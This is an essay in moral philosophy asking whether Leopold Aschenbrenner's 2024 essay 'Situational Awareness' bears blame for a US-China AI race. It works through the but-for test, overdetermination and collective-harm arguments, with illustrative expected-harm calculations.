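# Does one essay add blame to an AI race that was already under way?

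## The argument that one essay adds no blame

"Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead" is a book-length essay on the future of artificial intelligence, published on 4 June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the Superalignment team at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work, by about 2027, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, soon after. He urged the United States to get there before China. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) thought the AGI forecast rested on assumptions that needed closer scrutiny.

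Critics hold that essays like this one contribute to an arms race. One could reply on the author's behalf that the race was already under way, so one more essay changed nothing and its author bears no blame for what followed. Whether this reply works depends partly on recent history and partly on the old problem in moral philosophy of how to blame people for harms that would have happened without them.

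### The chapter on China

Aschenbrenner begins his case about China, in the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", with military power. He argues that a country with superintelligence could run billions of automated scientists and get through decades of weapons research in a few years. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of twenty to thirty years beat the fourth-largest army in the world in a hundred hours of ground fighting. The coalition had 292 dead, and Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might count for as much, and might even let a country destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could launch them.

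He then argues that China could compete. It could build data centres faster than the United States, because in the previous decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the whole American grid has. It could also steal American algorithms, because security at the leading laboratories was so poor. He therefore recommends locking down the laboratories, building the big computing clusters on American soil, and having the AI companies work with the military and the intelligence agencies. He calls superintelligence a matter of national security and writes that "the United States must win".

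Aschenbrenner's chapter does not describe a race in full swing, which is important for the reply on his behalf. He writes of what will happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI", and he says the American government is only slowly starting to move. He expects the technology itself to wake both governments, as yearly leaps in capability and soaring AI revenues make its importance plain to everyone.

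### The quarrel on the Effective Altruism Forum

On 19 November 2024, a bipartisan commission of the US Congress proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to develop AI at least as smart as people. Martina and Tong (2024) reported the proposal for Reuters in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*. Larks (2024) shared the news the same day, under the same title, on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Many of the movement's members worry about catastrophe from AI.

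The next morning a commenter with the username sapphire blamed the movement itself, writing that an arms race was "about the least safe way to approach" AGI "and we contributed to this". Sapphire said that many important people had read Aschenbrenner's essay and that he had promoted it hard, but added that "the background work predates Leopold's involvement."

Others disagreed about how far the community was responsible. MichaelDickens shared the dismay but did not feel that he had contributed, though he thought he could perhaps have done more to prevent it. Akash asked whether the community had made Aschenbrenner write that particular chapter, and whether any of its earlier work had argued for an arms race, since the consensus seemed to be against one. Habryka answered that a "non-trivial fraction" of Aschenbrenner's influence and intellectual growth came from the community, and doubted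 that he would have written the essay without it. Sharmake doubted that there was much of a race to join, finding the evidence that China was racing to AGI very thin and comparing the whole story to the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles.

In their comments, Habryka and sapphire both trace blame back from the essay to the people who came before it. Sapphire mentions the earlier work to blame more people, but a defender of Aschenbrenner can use the same work to argue that he isn't at fault.

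### The defence in premises

Written out, the defence runs as follows.

1. Before June 2024 politicians in both American parties already used race rhetoric about China, and China had published its national AI plan in 2017.
2. So the race would have gone the same way without the essay.
3. A contribution that changes nothing about an outcome carries no blame for that outcome.
4. So the essay adds no blame for the race.

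"Race rhetoric" here means public claims that the United States and China are in a contest over AI which one side must win.

The opening premise is factual, and anyone can check it against dated speeches, laws and plans. Some of the evidence is harder to date. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an account of President Biden's White House according to which every background conversation with his senior people "came back to China". That fits the claim that both parties shared this theme, but the account looks back over a whole presidency, so it doesn't show how much of the talk came before June 2024.

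The claim that the race would have gone the same way without Aschenbrenner's essay is counterfactual, and no document records what would have happened. It is also a strong claim, because an act makes a difference to an outcome if, without the act, the outcome would have been absent, later, weaker or otherwise changed. If the essay made no difference, the race would have had the same speed, intensity and goal without it.

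Earlier rhetoric is evidence that an AI race was already under way, but it doesn't prove it, partly because "race" can mean two things. The United States and China have competed over AI in the economy, research, chips and the military. This general competition has no finish line. An AGI race is a contest to build AGI first, in the belief that the winner gains a lasting advantage. A rivalry over chips and market share could in principle go on for decades without either government adopting that belief. China's 2017 AI plan is good evidence of general competition but much weaker evidence of an AGI race.

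*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also includes the opinion that the narrative of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. On this view, its stronger forms come almost exclusively from the West, and the real race to AGI is between companies mostly headquartered in the United States. If that is right, politicians in both American parties can talk of a race that China has not entered, so the fact that they do doesn't establish that a US-China race exists. Their talk would then contribute more to starting one, which makes any prominent piece of it harder to dismiss.

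The claim that a contribution which changes nothing carries no blame is a moral one, so evidence about Washington or Beijing has no bearing on it. Philosophers have mostly discussed a related question, whether a person has any reason to hold back from an act that makes no difference. *when is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, accepts a limited answer that favours the defence. If everyone else is set on a harmful course and certain to follow it whatever you do, refusing to join in is pointless and the fault lies with them. Both conditions are strict, and nobody could claim certainty about the politics of AI in the summer of 2024. The philosopher Julia Nefsky describes the general position, that people have no reason to act otherwise in such cases, as "biting the bullet", and sets it aside. Neither text is about blame as such. Someone might have had no reason to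 stay silent and still deserve reproach, for instance because of what he hoped to bring about.

The conclusion follows from the counterfactual and moral premises together. The historical premise only supports the counterfactual one, so showing that race rhetoric was rarer before June 2024 than people suppose would not by itself defeat the argument. Aschenbrenner's own chapter suggests another way to support the counterfactual premise. If leaps in AI capability were going to alert both governments anyway, the race would have come even without him or the earlier speeches. But this shows at most that a race would have started at some point, and an essay that brought it forward by a year would still have made a difference.

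### Four ways of contributing

People who say that the essay "wasn't needed" may have quite different causal stories in mind. The example of a surprise party is enough to distinguish most of them.

An outcome is overdetermined when several causes bring it about at once and it would have occurred without any one of them. For example, two guests at a surprise party blurt out the secret to the guest of honour at the same moment. Either one alone would have spoiled the surprise.

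In pre-emption, one cause produces an outcome that another would otherwise have produced. For example, one guest gives away a surprise party while a second is crossing the room to do the same.

Joint causation is different because each contribution is needed. For example, one guest lets slip the date of a surprise party and another mentions the restaurant. Neither remark alone gives the party away, but the woman it is for works it out from the two together.

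Collective harm is harm that many acts cause together, although no single act seems to make a difference. For example, hundreds of people taking a short cut across a lawn can wear it to mud, though nobody can identify a single crossing that did the damage.

The defence fits overdetermination and pre-emption best, because in both the outcome would have occurred without the act. Whether that excuses anyone is still open. In the pre-emption case, the guest who spoke first did spoil the surprise, and few people would excuse her because someone else was about to. If the race came from joint causation, the defence fails, because the race would not have happened without the essay. Perhaps general hostility to China supplied the motive and Aschenbrenner supplied the idea of a decisive finish line, and neither would have produced an AGI race alone. It is less clear whether the defence fits collective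 harm, because some acts may make a difference even if no single act seems to.

A race can speed up, draw in new runners and change its goal after it has begun, so an essay could still affect it. The phrase "already under way" suggests that Aschenbrenner caused nothing, like a guest who mentions a surprise party after the secret is out, but that comparison would fit only if a race could not change once it had begun.

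### What the blame is for, and when to judge it

Even if the defence succeeds, it clears Aschenbrenner only of what might be called marginal blame for the race, meaning any extra blame he bears for it because the essay appeared. He could still deserve blame for publishing the essay if it was reckless or overstated its evidence, just as a driver who runs a red light at an empty junction deserves blame even though there is no crash. The defence also does not answer complaints about the essay's tone, or about how hard he promoted it, unless the critic's point is that this conduct worsened the race.

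Even if the essay changed nothing, Aschenbrenner may not have had good reason in June 2024 to expect that. Someone who posts a letter betraying a friend's secret, unaware that the morning paper has already printed it, changes nothing but fully expected to make a difference. When Aschenbrenner wrote, he could see the existing rhetoric about China but not the commission's proposal, which came five months later. He also wrote to persuade, arguing that AGI was a threat to national security and that it was time for the United States to treat it as one. It would be odd to write that while confidently expecting it to have no effect. This is a real difficulty for a defence that rests on what he could foresee. A defence that rests on what actually happened avoids this difficulty, but it has to show what actually happened.

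### Whether a race would be harmful

The question of blame arises only if the race is harmful. If racing is the right policy, arguing that Aschenbrenner's essay changed nothing would only deny him credit.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race is harmful because it carries three risks. The United States might lose. The race might set off a war, as states automate military decisions and lose track of who is ahead. Haste would also take time and money away from keeping advanced AI under human control. They consider loss of control potentially far worse than the other two risks, because it could end in human extinction.

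Aschenbrenner thought that losing would be worse than racing. A dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent, policing its people with perfectly obedient machines, and could impose its will on other countries. He also argued that a two-year lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and get safety right, while a two-month lead would not. He called hopes for a treaty "fanciful", since either side could break out of one in secret and gain an overwhelming advantage within months. His plan was to win clearly first and then offer China a settlement.

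Rendall and colleagues find this plan full of unargued assumptions. It assumes that China would do nothing while its rival approached a decisive advantage, though states in that position have sometimes gone to war. It also assumes that Washington would use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration wants to. An American monopoly could also serve a dictator at home. These are good objections to the plan, but they do less to show that China would stay out of a race if the United States held back. As evidence for that, Rendall and colleagues say that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and that neither country shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

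Aschenbrenner and his critics agree that the greatest dangers come from a tight race. They disagree largely about whether such a race was coming anyway. If it was, a long lead looks better than a short one. If it wasn't, urging a government to race helps to create the danger, and Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could "goad" China into a contest it has not yet joined. If they are right, Aschenbrenner's advice loses its main support, because the race depended on what Americans said and did. The defence of his essay needs only the narrower claim that the race was coming regardless of what he said, which could still be true because so many other Americans were saying similar things.

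## The view that a text which changed nothing carries no blame

The moral premise in the defence of Aschenbrenner is close to what lawyers call the but-for test. Under this test of causation, speeding caused a crash only if the crash would not have happened but for the speeding. Applied to blame, the test implies that an act is to blame for a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. If a doctor sends a poisoned man home without examining him, and no treatment could have saved him, she has wronged him but did not cause his death.

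Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, quote the philosopher Frank Jackson's claim that "the morality of an action depends on the difference it makes". The usual reason not to harm people is that harm leaves them worse off, or risks doing so. If an act leaves everyone where they would have been anyway, nobody seems to have a complaint against the person who did it. If Aschenbrenner's essay changed nothing, someone who suffered from an AI race could not truthfully tell him that she would have been safer if he had not published it.

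### The Sunday drive

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, applied this kind of reasoning to climate change. He imagined driving a gas-guzzling sport utility vehicle on a Sunday afternoon, purely for pleasure. He accepted that climate change is a grave problem and that governments ought to deal with it. According to the University of Colorado's teaching notes, *Against Individual Responsibility (Sinnott-Armstrong)*, he even felt that the drive was wrong. But he tested a series of moral principles and found none that supported this feeling.

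Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked whether any moral principle forbids a single drive for pleasure. The obvious candidate is that we must not harm others. He replied that one drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for climate change, which would happen without it and would not happen if nobody else burned fuel, and that no storm or drought can be traced to it. He compared the driver to someone who pours a quart of water into a river that is about to flood because of torrential rain. He gave a similar answer to the principle that we must not make a problem worse, because climate change is worse only if more people or animals suffer, and one drive adds no victims. Against the principle that we must not raise the risk of harm, he doubted that one drive raises it at all, and he pointed out that a ban on every small risk would rule out nearly everything people do.

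Other principles concern what people do together. One is that it is wrong to join a group whose combined acts cause harm. Sinnott-Armstrong's counterexample, according to a College of Charleston outline of his paper *It's Not My Fault*, is an airport so noisy with conversation that some passengers miss their flights. He thought you do nothing wrong by talking loudly there if everyone else is going to do so anyway. Another principle is that it is wrong to do what would be disastrous if everyone did it. But it would be disastrous if nobody had children, and people may still choose to have none.

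He also considered principles that have little to do with effects. He asked why joyriding should be thought to show a vice if it is fun and harms nobody. He rejected the suggestion that we should already obey the laws a good government would pass, because a citizen who favours a higher fuel tax needn't send the government the difference. Immanuel Kant's ethics didn't show that joyriding is wrong either, he thought, because everyone could drive such a car without contradiction and the driver uses nobody as a mere means.

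Much of this carries over to an essay. If Washington was already as loud about China as the airport was, one more essay would seem as innocent as one more conversation there. But Sinnott-Armstrong's reply to the objection that the driver sets a bad example carries over badly. He answered that climate change is too big for a few imitators to matter. According to the University of Colorado notes, the objection would also condemn only very popular drivers. An author who writes to persuade a government is trying to be imitated, and sapphire complained that many important people had read this essay.

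Sinnott-Armstrong also allowed an exception. In his example, five people are pushing a car towards a cliff with someone inside, three would be enough, and you join in. Your push is neither necessary nor sufficient for the death, yet he counted it as a cause, because you intend the harm and because the act is unusual. Unusualness matters in the same way when we say that striking a match caused a fire and don't mention the oxygen, which is always there. The Sunday driver does something ordinary and means no harm. Aschenbrenner falls somewhere between the driver and the person who helps to push the car. A book-length plea for the United States to reach superintelligence first is hardly as ordinary as a drive, and he wanted his country to win, but he did not want the war or the loss of control that critics fear from a race.

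### Robinson's island

Barry and Øverland give the sceptic about such cases a simpler example, in which everyone knows the facts. Robinson lives on a small island in a lake. Fifty-one people, including Tom, shovel garden waste into the lake until the water covers the island and Robinson drowns. If Robinson would have survived without Tom's waste, Tom plainly had a reason not to add it. If Robinson had already drowned when Tom arrived, it is hard to see how Tom wronged him. The case is difficult when the other fifty people are more than enough to drown Robinson, whatever Tom does.

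The sceptic thinks that Tom then has no reason to hold back, since he gets rid of his waste and leaves nobody worse off. Many people still feel that he does something wrong, but the sceptic can explain the feeling away. We associate shovelling waste into lakes with drowned islanders, even when the drowning doesn't depend on this shovelful. And because people in real life can rarely be sure that their own contribution makes no difference, we judge Tom as if he were risking Robinson's life.

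That last explanation helps the sceptic more than it helps Aschenbrenner, because it implies that people who are unsure of their effect have a reason to hold back. Unlike Tom, who knows how many others are shovelling, Aschenbrenner was not certain of his effect.

Barry and Øverland raise a further difficulty for the sceptic. Suppose someone could still rescue Robinson, but only by placing a heavy burden on the shovellers. It seems fair to ask much more of Tom than of a passer-by who had nothing to do with the flood. A sceptic who thinks Tom did nothing wrong has to explain why this is fair, or deny that it is. Similarly, if people who called for an AI race should do more to calm it than people who never mentioned it, they seem to owe something for their calls, even if those calls changed nothing. A sceptic might say that prominent authors should do more because others listen to them, but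 that would apply equally to a famous novelist who had never written about China. The difficulty is real but not fatal. Barry and Øverland call scepticism "a powerful position" and don't try to disprove it. They offer a rival account, on which Tom should worry about the chance that his waste will be part of what actually drowns Robinson.

### Removing the essay

To apply the but-for test to an author, we name a harm and ask how much of it would have happened without the essay. The answer depends heavily on which harm we name. If it is the general competition between the United States and China, almost all of it would have happened anyway, because the competition was older than the essay. If it is an AGI race, the answer depends on whether officials would have come to believe in one without Aschenbrenner.

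A critic could get around this view by describing the harm in ever finer detail. Barry and Øverland discuss two rocks that break a window together. Either alone would have broken it, but perhaps in a slightly different pattern, so each thrower made a difference to exactly how the glass broke. Similarly, almost any widely read essay makes a difference, if only to the wording of somebody's speech. A defender could cheat in the opposite direction by describing the harm so vaguely that nothing could have altered it. It seems fairest to count the changes that would matter to the people at risk, such as when a race begins, how fast it goes and how much care the racers take.

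The result of the but-for test also depends on what we imagine removing. If we remove only the text, Aschenbrenner might still have made the same case in interviews and private meetings, with much the same result. The essay would then carry no blame under the test, but he could still be to blame for promoting its ideas.

### Three excuses

People who say an essay changed nothing often conflate three claims: that the harm would have happened anyway, that someone else would have written the essay, and that the author's part was too small to notice.

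The defence needs the claim that the harm was coming anyway, meaning that other causes were enough to produce it without the essay or anything like it. Evidence for this claim would have to concern those other causes, such as what officials already believed and were planning.

The defence that someone else would have written the essay tends to concede that an essay of this kind mattered. It also needs different evidence, namely a likely author with a similar argument and audience who would have published at about the same time. Even with that evidence, it is a doubtful excuse. Barry and Øverland describe two arsonists, Al and Jonathan, who each start a fire to burn down Martin's house, and Al's fire gets there first. The house would have burned down without Al, so on the but-for test he is not to blame for its loss, though he plainly burned it down. A defender of the test could reply that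 Al is to blame for the house burning at that moment, in that fire. But that reply would also blame a friend who delayed Al with a phone call, since she affected when the house burned too, and nobody would call her an arsonist.

Someone who says "My part was too small to notice" concedes that he made a slight difference. Sinnott-Armstrong's example shows why that isn't enough. A thousand men are dying of thirst, and someone takes one drop of water from each to fill a squirt gun. No one will notice the loss, but Sinnott-Armstrong thought that taking the water harms them. He thought the Sunday drive was different because it takes nothing from anyone. So an author who relies on the smallness of his part is no longer relying on the but-for test and is arguing about how much blame he deserves. He also has to account for thresholds, since a small push can occasionally set off a large change.

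### The gang with one member too many

The most awkward case for the but-for test involves two assassins who agree to shoot the same man at the same moment. Either bullet would kill him, so he would have died even if one of them had not fired, and under the test neither is to blame. According to a newsletter from the philosophy department at Indiana University, if being unnecessary were an excuse, you could avoid blame for any crime by recruiting one more person than it required. If a safe takes four burglars to lift, four who stole it would all be guilty, but if they brought a fifth, all five would be innocent. The newsletter concludes that every participant is fully responsible, whether or not the others could have managed alone.

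A defender of the view can reply that the assassins and the burglars act together. In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) discuss the murder of Julius Caesar by twenty-three senators. They suppose that fewer stabs would have killed him, so no single stab made a difference to his death. They still hold each senator responsible, because the senators conspired and each intended to kill. Sunday drivers don't conspire or intend to warm the planet. Authors who write separately about China look more like the drivers, since nobody recruited Aschenbrenner to give the other hawks the excuse that they weren't needed.

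This reply answers the recruitment objection, because recruiting somebody takes an agreement and scattered authors have none. But if the assassins are guilty, a contribution that changes nothing can still carry blame. The premise therefore has to be narrowed to people who neither act in concert nor intend the harm. A defender of Aschenbrenner must then show that he did neither, and evidence about what Washington was already saying in 2023 won't show that.

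Agreement can't be the whole explanation either. Suppose two gunmen who have never heard of each other happen to shoot the same man at the same instant. Each looks as guilty as the partners did. Schaffer argues in *Overdetermining Causes* that when two rocks shatter a window at once, each throw is a cause. The same reasoning would make each gunman a cause of the death. The sceptic could say that each is guilty only of attempted murder, but that would imply that nobody killed the man.

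We can remove the intention to harm as well. Suppose two factory owners, unaware of each other, each carelessly release enough poison into a river to kill a village downstream. Neither release was necessary for the deaths, because the other would have caused them anyway, but it would be very odd to blame neither owner. Sinnott-Armstrong can blame them, because he also counts an act as a cause when it is sufficient for the harm, as each release was. But one essay almost certainly could not start an AI race alone. So the reply about scattered authors succeeds for someone whose text was neither necessary nor sufficient, who coordinated with nobody and who intended no harm. That may well describe most people who wrote about China and AI. It fits Aschenbrenner less well, because he intended the race, even if he did not intend its dangers.

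### What the view still allows

Sinnott-Armstrong thought that governments were failing in their obligations on climate change, and that individuals had a duty to press them to act. *Collective Impact*, which also defends a sceptical position, assigns the obligations to governments or regulators and to those who profit from the harm. On either view, the main blame for a dangerous AI race would fall on the governments that chose to run it. On the second view, some blame could also fall on an author who made money from the race.

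The duty to press governments is a problem for anyone who uses the argument to defend Aschenbrenner. One objection in the College of Charleston outline is that if one person's driving is too small to matter, one person's politics may be too, so the duty to press governments would disappear along with the duty not to drive. But if political efforts matter enough to be a duty, Aschenbrenner's essay might matter too, since it was written to change a government's policy and so is more like campaigning than driving.

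The view also allows criticism that has nothing to do with obligation. In a passage quoted in Improbable Research's *'JoyGuzzling'* (2018), Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong say it may be "optimal or virtuous" to refrain from joyguzzling. By the same standard, one could admire a writer who decided against publishing a call to race, without thinking that everyone else had a duty to do the same.

A sceptic can still blame an author for a careless or dishonest text, whatever it caused. Someone who invents a figure for China's spending on AI has lied to his readers, even if nobody in Washington reads the text.

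## The view that one essay may have made a difference

The but-for test depends on what a text changed, which nobody can know on the day of publication. An author can still consider what the text might change and how likely each change is. An act's expected difference is the sum of its possible effects, each multiplied by its probability. The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that many acts that seem to change nothing have a considerable expected difference. He agrees with the sceptic that an act matters through its effects, but he denies that people in these cases can be confident their acts will have none. If he is right, Aschenbrenner was not entitled to assume that the race would go the same way without his essay.

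### The butcher's order

Kagan's main example is a shopper at a butcher's counter. Kagan assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than the shopper gains by eating it. The butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25, so most shoppers don't affect his orders. But a shopper who has no idea how many chickens have been sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected harm of buying one is one chicken's suffering. The expected harm would be the same if the butcher ordered 100 chickens after every 100 sales, because the chance of triggering an order would fall to 1 in 100 while the order rose to 100.

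Kagan then clarifies that whether a buyer makes a difference depends on the total sold that day, not on being the one who buys the 25th chicken. If exactly 25 people buy chickens, any one of them could have prevented the order by staying away. If 67 people buy, none of them could have, not even the person who bought the 50th, because the next customer would have taken the total to 50 instead.

The calculation depends on the shopper not knowing how many other people will buy chickens. Kagan imagines that the shopper has proof that exactly 66 others will buy one today. The shopper's chicken would be the 67th, so its expected harm is zero. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by their results, then has no objection to buying it. He leaves aside the chance that the purchase encourages other people to buy chickens too.

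### Fifty texts

Suppose a harmful policy, perhaps a government programme to race to superintelligence, will be adopted if, and only if, at least 50 influential texts support it, and the policy would cause 1,000 units of harm. An author is deciding whether to publish one such text. It makes a difference only if exactly 49 others appear. With fewer, the policy fails even if the author publishes, and with more, it is adopted even if the author doesn't.

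If the author thinks every number of other texts from 0 to 99 is equally likely, the chance of exactly 49 is 1 in 100 and the expected harm is 10 units. Now suppose the author has been following the debate and expects about 120 others. If this belief follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10, about two-thirds of the probability lies between 110 and 130. The chance of exactly 49 is then about 4.5 in ten trillion, and the expected harm is less than a billionth of a unit. With an expected surplus this large, the essay has practically no expected effect on whether the policy comes.

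The result depends heavily on how sure the author is about the number of other texts. In the last three rows of this table, the author expects 120, and only the standard deviation changes.

| Belief about the number of other texts | Chance that exactly 49 appear | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Any number from 0 to 99, equally likely | 1 in 100 | 10 units |
| About 120, standard deviation 40 | about 1 in 480 | about 2 units |
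| About 120, standard deviation 20 | about 1 in 27,000 | about 0.04 units |
| About 120, standard deviation 10 | about 4.5 in ten trillion | less than a billionth of a unit |

The author might also doubt the estimate itself. Suppose he gives the narrow estimate in the last row a 9 in 10 chance of being right, and otherwise treats every number from 0 to 99 as equally likely. The expected harm is then 1 unit, almost all of it from the 1 in 10 chance that he has misread the debate. So "plenty of people are saying this already" is a weak excuse if it is only a best guess.

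An essay written to persuade may prompt other texts, an effect of the kind Kagan leaves aside. If it prompts four other influential texts, it counts as five, and it makes the difference if there would otherwise have been between 45 and 49. For the author who has no idea how many others there will be, the chance of that is 5 in 100 and the expected harm is 50 units. For the author with the reliable surplus, the expected harm is still negligible.

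Kagan's conclusion is about what people should do. He notes that most of the acts he condemns will turn out to do no harm, and he avoids calling them wrong. His conclusion supports blaming people for such acts only if they can deserve blame for risking harm that never happens, as we usually think drunk drivers do.

### How often there is a reliable surplus

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, Mark Budolfson (2018) thinks that real cases usually resemble the author with the reliable surplus. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month in his basement, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gives the rest to a neighbour for his stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A buyer who knows all this should put the expected effect of one purchase at essentially zero, because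 sales have never come near that tipping point.

Budolfson objects that Kagan treats the buyer as knowing only that there is a threshold somewhere. People usually also know that shops and wholesalers keep buffers, which absorb a single purchase before a farmer hears of it. The buffers needn't be large as long as they are reliable. Budolfson compares this to a large election in which voters know that one candidate has a clear lead, so the chance of casting the deciding vote is almost infinitesimal.

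A defender of Aschenbrenner could say the same of Washington, where there may have been far more calls for toughness on China than any policy needed. But Budolfson takes buffers to show that expected consequences can't explain why we ought to cooperate in such cases, not that it's all right to join in. He points out that if factory farmers deliberately wasted more birds, so that no single purchase could matter, someone who looked only at consequences would have to stop objecting to the purchases. The problem of the fifth burglar arises here too, since a lobby that wanted an AI race could commission a hundred hawkish essays and make each author's expected difference almost vanish.

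The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies, in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), that buffers protect us from thresholds only if other people's behaviour is predictable. When a social movement is urging people to change, anyone thinking of changing should be quite unsure how many others will do the same. The point applies well to essays about AI. Sales in the Richard example had been steady for years, but Aschenbrenner expected leaps in AI capability to transform how governments thought about AI, so he could hardly treat the debate as stable.

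Brian Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, adds that a buffer moves a threshold further away but doesn't remove it. The expected effect of an act comes close to zero only for someone who knows in detail where the threshold now lies and how many other people will act. Learning more will usually lower the expected effect, but will raise it for the rare person who is at the threshold. The Richard example supplies all these details, but nobody has comparable information about American politics. We don't know how many texts it takes to move a government, or whether counting texts is a sensible way to measure the pressure on it. Giving every author Kagan's odds would also be a mistake, but the defence requires a confidence about Washington that is hard to justify.

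Hedden also notes that an act can be wrong even if its expected effect is far below the average. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of a hundred chicken dinners, a 1 in 100 chance of causing that suffering is enough to make one dinner wrong. Critics of an AI race fear human extinction, so even a very small chance of causing it might be enough. But Aschenbrenner thought that losing the race would be catastrophic as well, so someone who shared his view would weigh a large expected benefit against that risk. Chappell has noticed that people who say one vote makes no difference often switch, when challenged, to saying that nobody knows which candidate is better. That is a separate argument, and a defender of the essay who switches from "it changed nothing" to "the race may be a good thing" has changed the subject in the same way.

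### Harms without an obvious threshold

The examples of the butcher and the fifty texts each have a tipping point, but some harms don't seem to have one. Kagan adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a victim is wired to a machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. One switch adds so little current that the victim can't tell whether it is on, yet all thousand together cause agony. It looks as if no single switch has even a chance of mattering.

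Kagan argues that such a case is impossible. With every switch off, the victim says that he is not in pain. If no switch changes how he feels, he must give the same answer after each one, even after the thousandth, when he would be in agony. So at least one switch must change how he feels. Kagan adds that we may miss the change if we compare only neighbouring settings, but it might show up when we compare both with a third, such as the setting with no current.

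Julia Nefsky disagreed in a reply published the same year, *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*. Chappell quotes two of her examples in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013). In one, every angler in a village takes one fish too many and the stock can no longer replenish itself. There may be no particular fish that made the difference, because there may be no sharp line between a healthy stock and an unhealthy one. In the other, someone raises the input to a machine by a billionth of a volt at a time, but the machine registers only whole kilovolts. Close to one kilovolt, the reading jumps from 0 to 1. Nefsky thinks that some fluctuation in the machine or its surroundings probably determines when the reading jumps, so we can't say that it would have stayed at 0 without the last tiny increase.

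Kagan's questioning of the victim also resembles the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, although removing them all does. According to Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, Nefsky replies that everyone has to solve this paradox, and that Kagan can't use it to refute his opponents.

Politics looks more like the kilovolt machine than a butcher's order book. Suppose a president announces an AI programme the week after a Chinese laboratory releases an impressive model. The release explains the timing, and no essay seems to have been decisive.

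In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), Chappell argues that Nefsky's examples rest on two mistakes. The "fluctuation fallacy" is to infer from the role of luck that there is no threshold. Given the fluctuation that actually occurred, there was some lowest voltage at which the machine would have jumped, and one of the increases took the voltage there, even if it wasn't the last one. By the same reasoning, given the Chinese release, some minimum amount of earlier advocacy would have been enough to lead the president to act. The "verbal vagueness fallacy" is to infer from a vague word that the facts it describes are vague. "Healthy" is a vague description of a fish stock, but the number of young fish is exact, and taking more fish lowers it gradually or in jumps. "The United States is racing China to AGI" is also vague, and nobody could name the day it became true. But the number of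 months a laboratory spends on safety tests is not vague, and that is what people at risk from a race have reason to care about.

A commenter called Doug objected to the 2013 post that some things that matter may themselves be vague. If two people divide millions of gallons of water, fairness seems to require only roughly equal shares, and there is no exact point at which shares stop being roughly equal. Chappell answered that each drop of inequality might be very slightly unfair, but admitted that he had no conclusive argument.

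His other three fallacies match things that people say about essays:

- "One essay has practically no chance of mattering" rounds a small chance down to zero. When the harm is enormous, the rounding can lose most of what matters.
- "Washington doesn't respond to a single essay" is the chunky fallacy. A government that responds to a large number of texts must respond at some point as the number grows by one.
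- "If he had been the only person saying it, nobody would have listened" is the first-increment fallacy. The first text may do nothing, but that tells us little about the fiftieth. Chappell thinks Sinnott-Armstrong makes this mistake about greenhouse gas emissions.

These are good replies to people who infer "none" from "small". They don't refute an author who has solid evidence of a surplus, because a chance of 4.5 in ten trillion is negligible when the harm is 1,000 units.

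Hedden has since defended thresholds by arguing that if each outcome in a series were exactly as bad as the one before, the last would be exactly as bad as the first. He allows that some outcomes may be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as their neighbours, and thinks consequentialists can usually handle those cases too. In *Making a vague difference* (2024), Gunnemyr finds that the leading theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every case of collective harm, but that crossing it may be imperceptible. If only perceptible changes matter morally, crossing the threshold may do no harm that counts. This is a serious problem for Kagan's argument about pain, but it matters much less for an AI race, because a war or a loss of control over AI would be terrible whether or not anyone noticed the step that led to it.

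### When, how strong and in what form

Even a perfectly reliable surplus shows only that the policy would have come without the essay. Critics also have reason to care about the policy's timing, strength and form.

Suppose the 120 texts appear at even intervals over two years, about one every six days, and the policy follows as soon as the fiftieth is out. If any one of the first fifty had never appeared, the policy would have come about six days later, after the next text. So an early contributor can be almost certain that the policy would have come anyway and still bring it forward by about six days.

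Let V be the harm of having the policy a year sooner. If the harm is proportional to time, an essay that brings the policy forward by one week does V/52 of harm, or about 0.019V. If V is 100 units, a tenth of the total harm in the example, that is 1.9 units. The same author's chance of tipping the decision added less than a billionth of a unit of expected harm.

A larger surplus of texts also reduces one text's effect on timing, but much less than it reduces the chance that the text is decisive. Ten times as many texts over the same two years would still be about fifteen hours apart. A text that appears after the government has decided can't bring the decision forward, so the order of the texts does matter for timing.

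Real texts don't arrive at even intervals, and governments often act on fixed dates. If the policy can pass only in an annual defence bill, a delay of six days will usually change nothing, but about 6 times in 365 it will make the policy miss the bill and wait another year. The expected delay is therefore still six days. Kagan's argument about the butcher works the same way. Budolfson would answer that an author who knows the timetable can often see that the deadline is far off.

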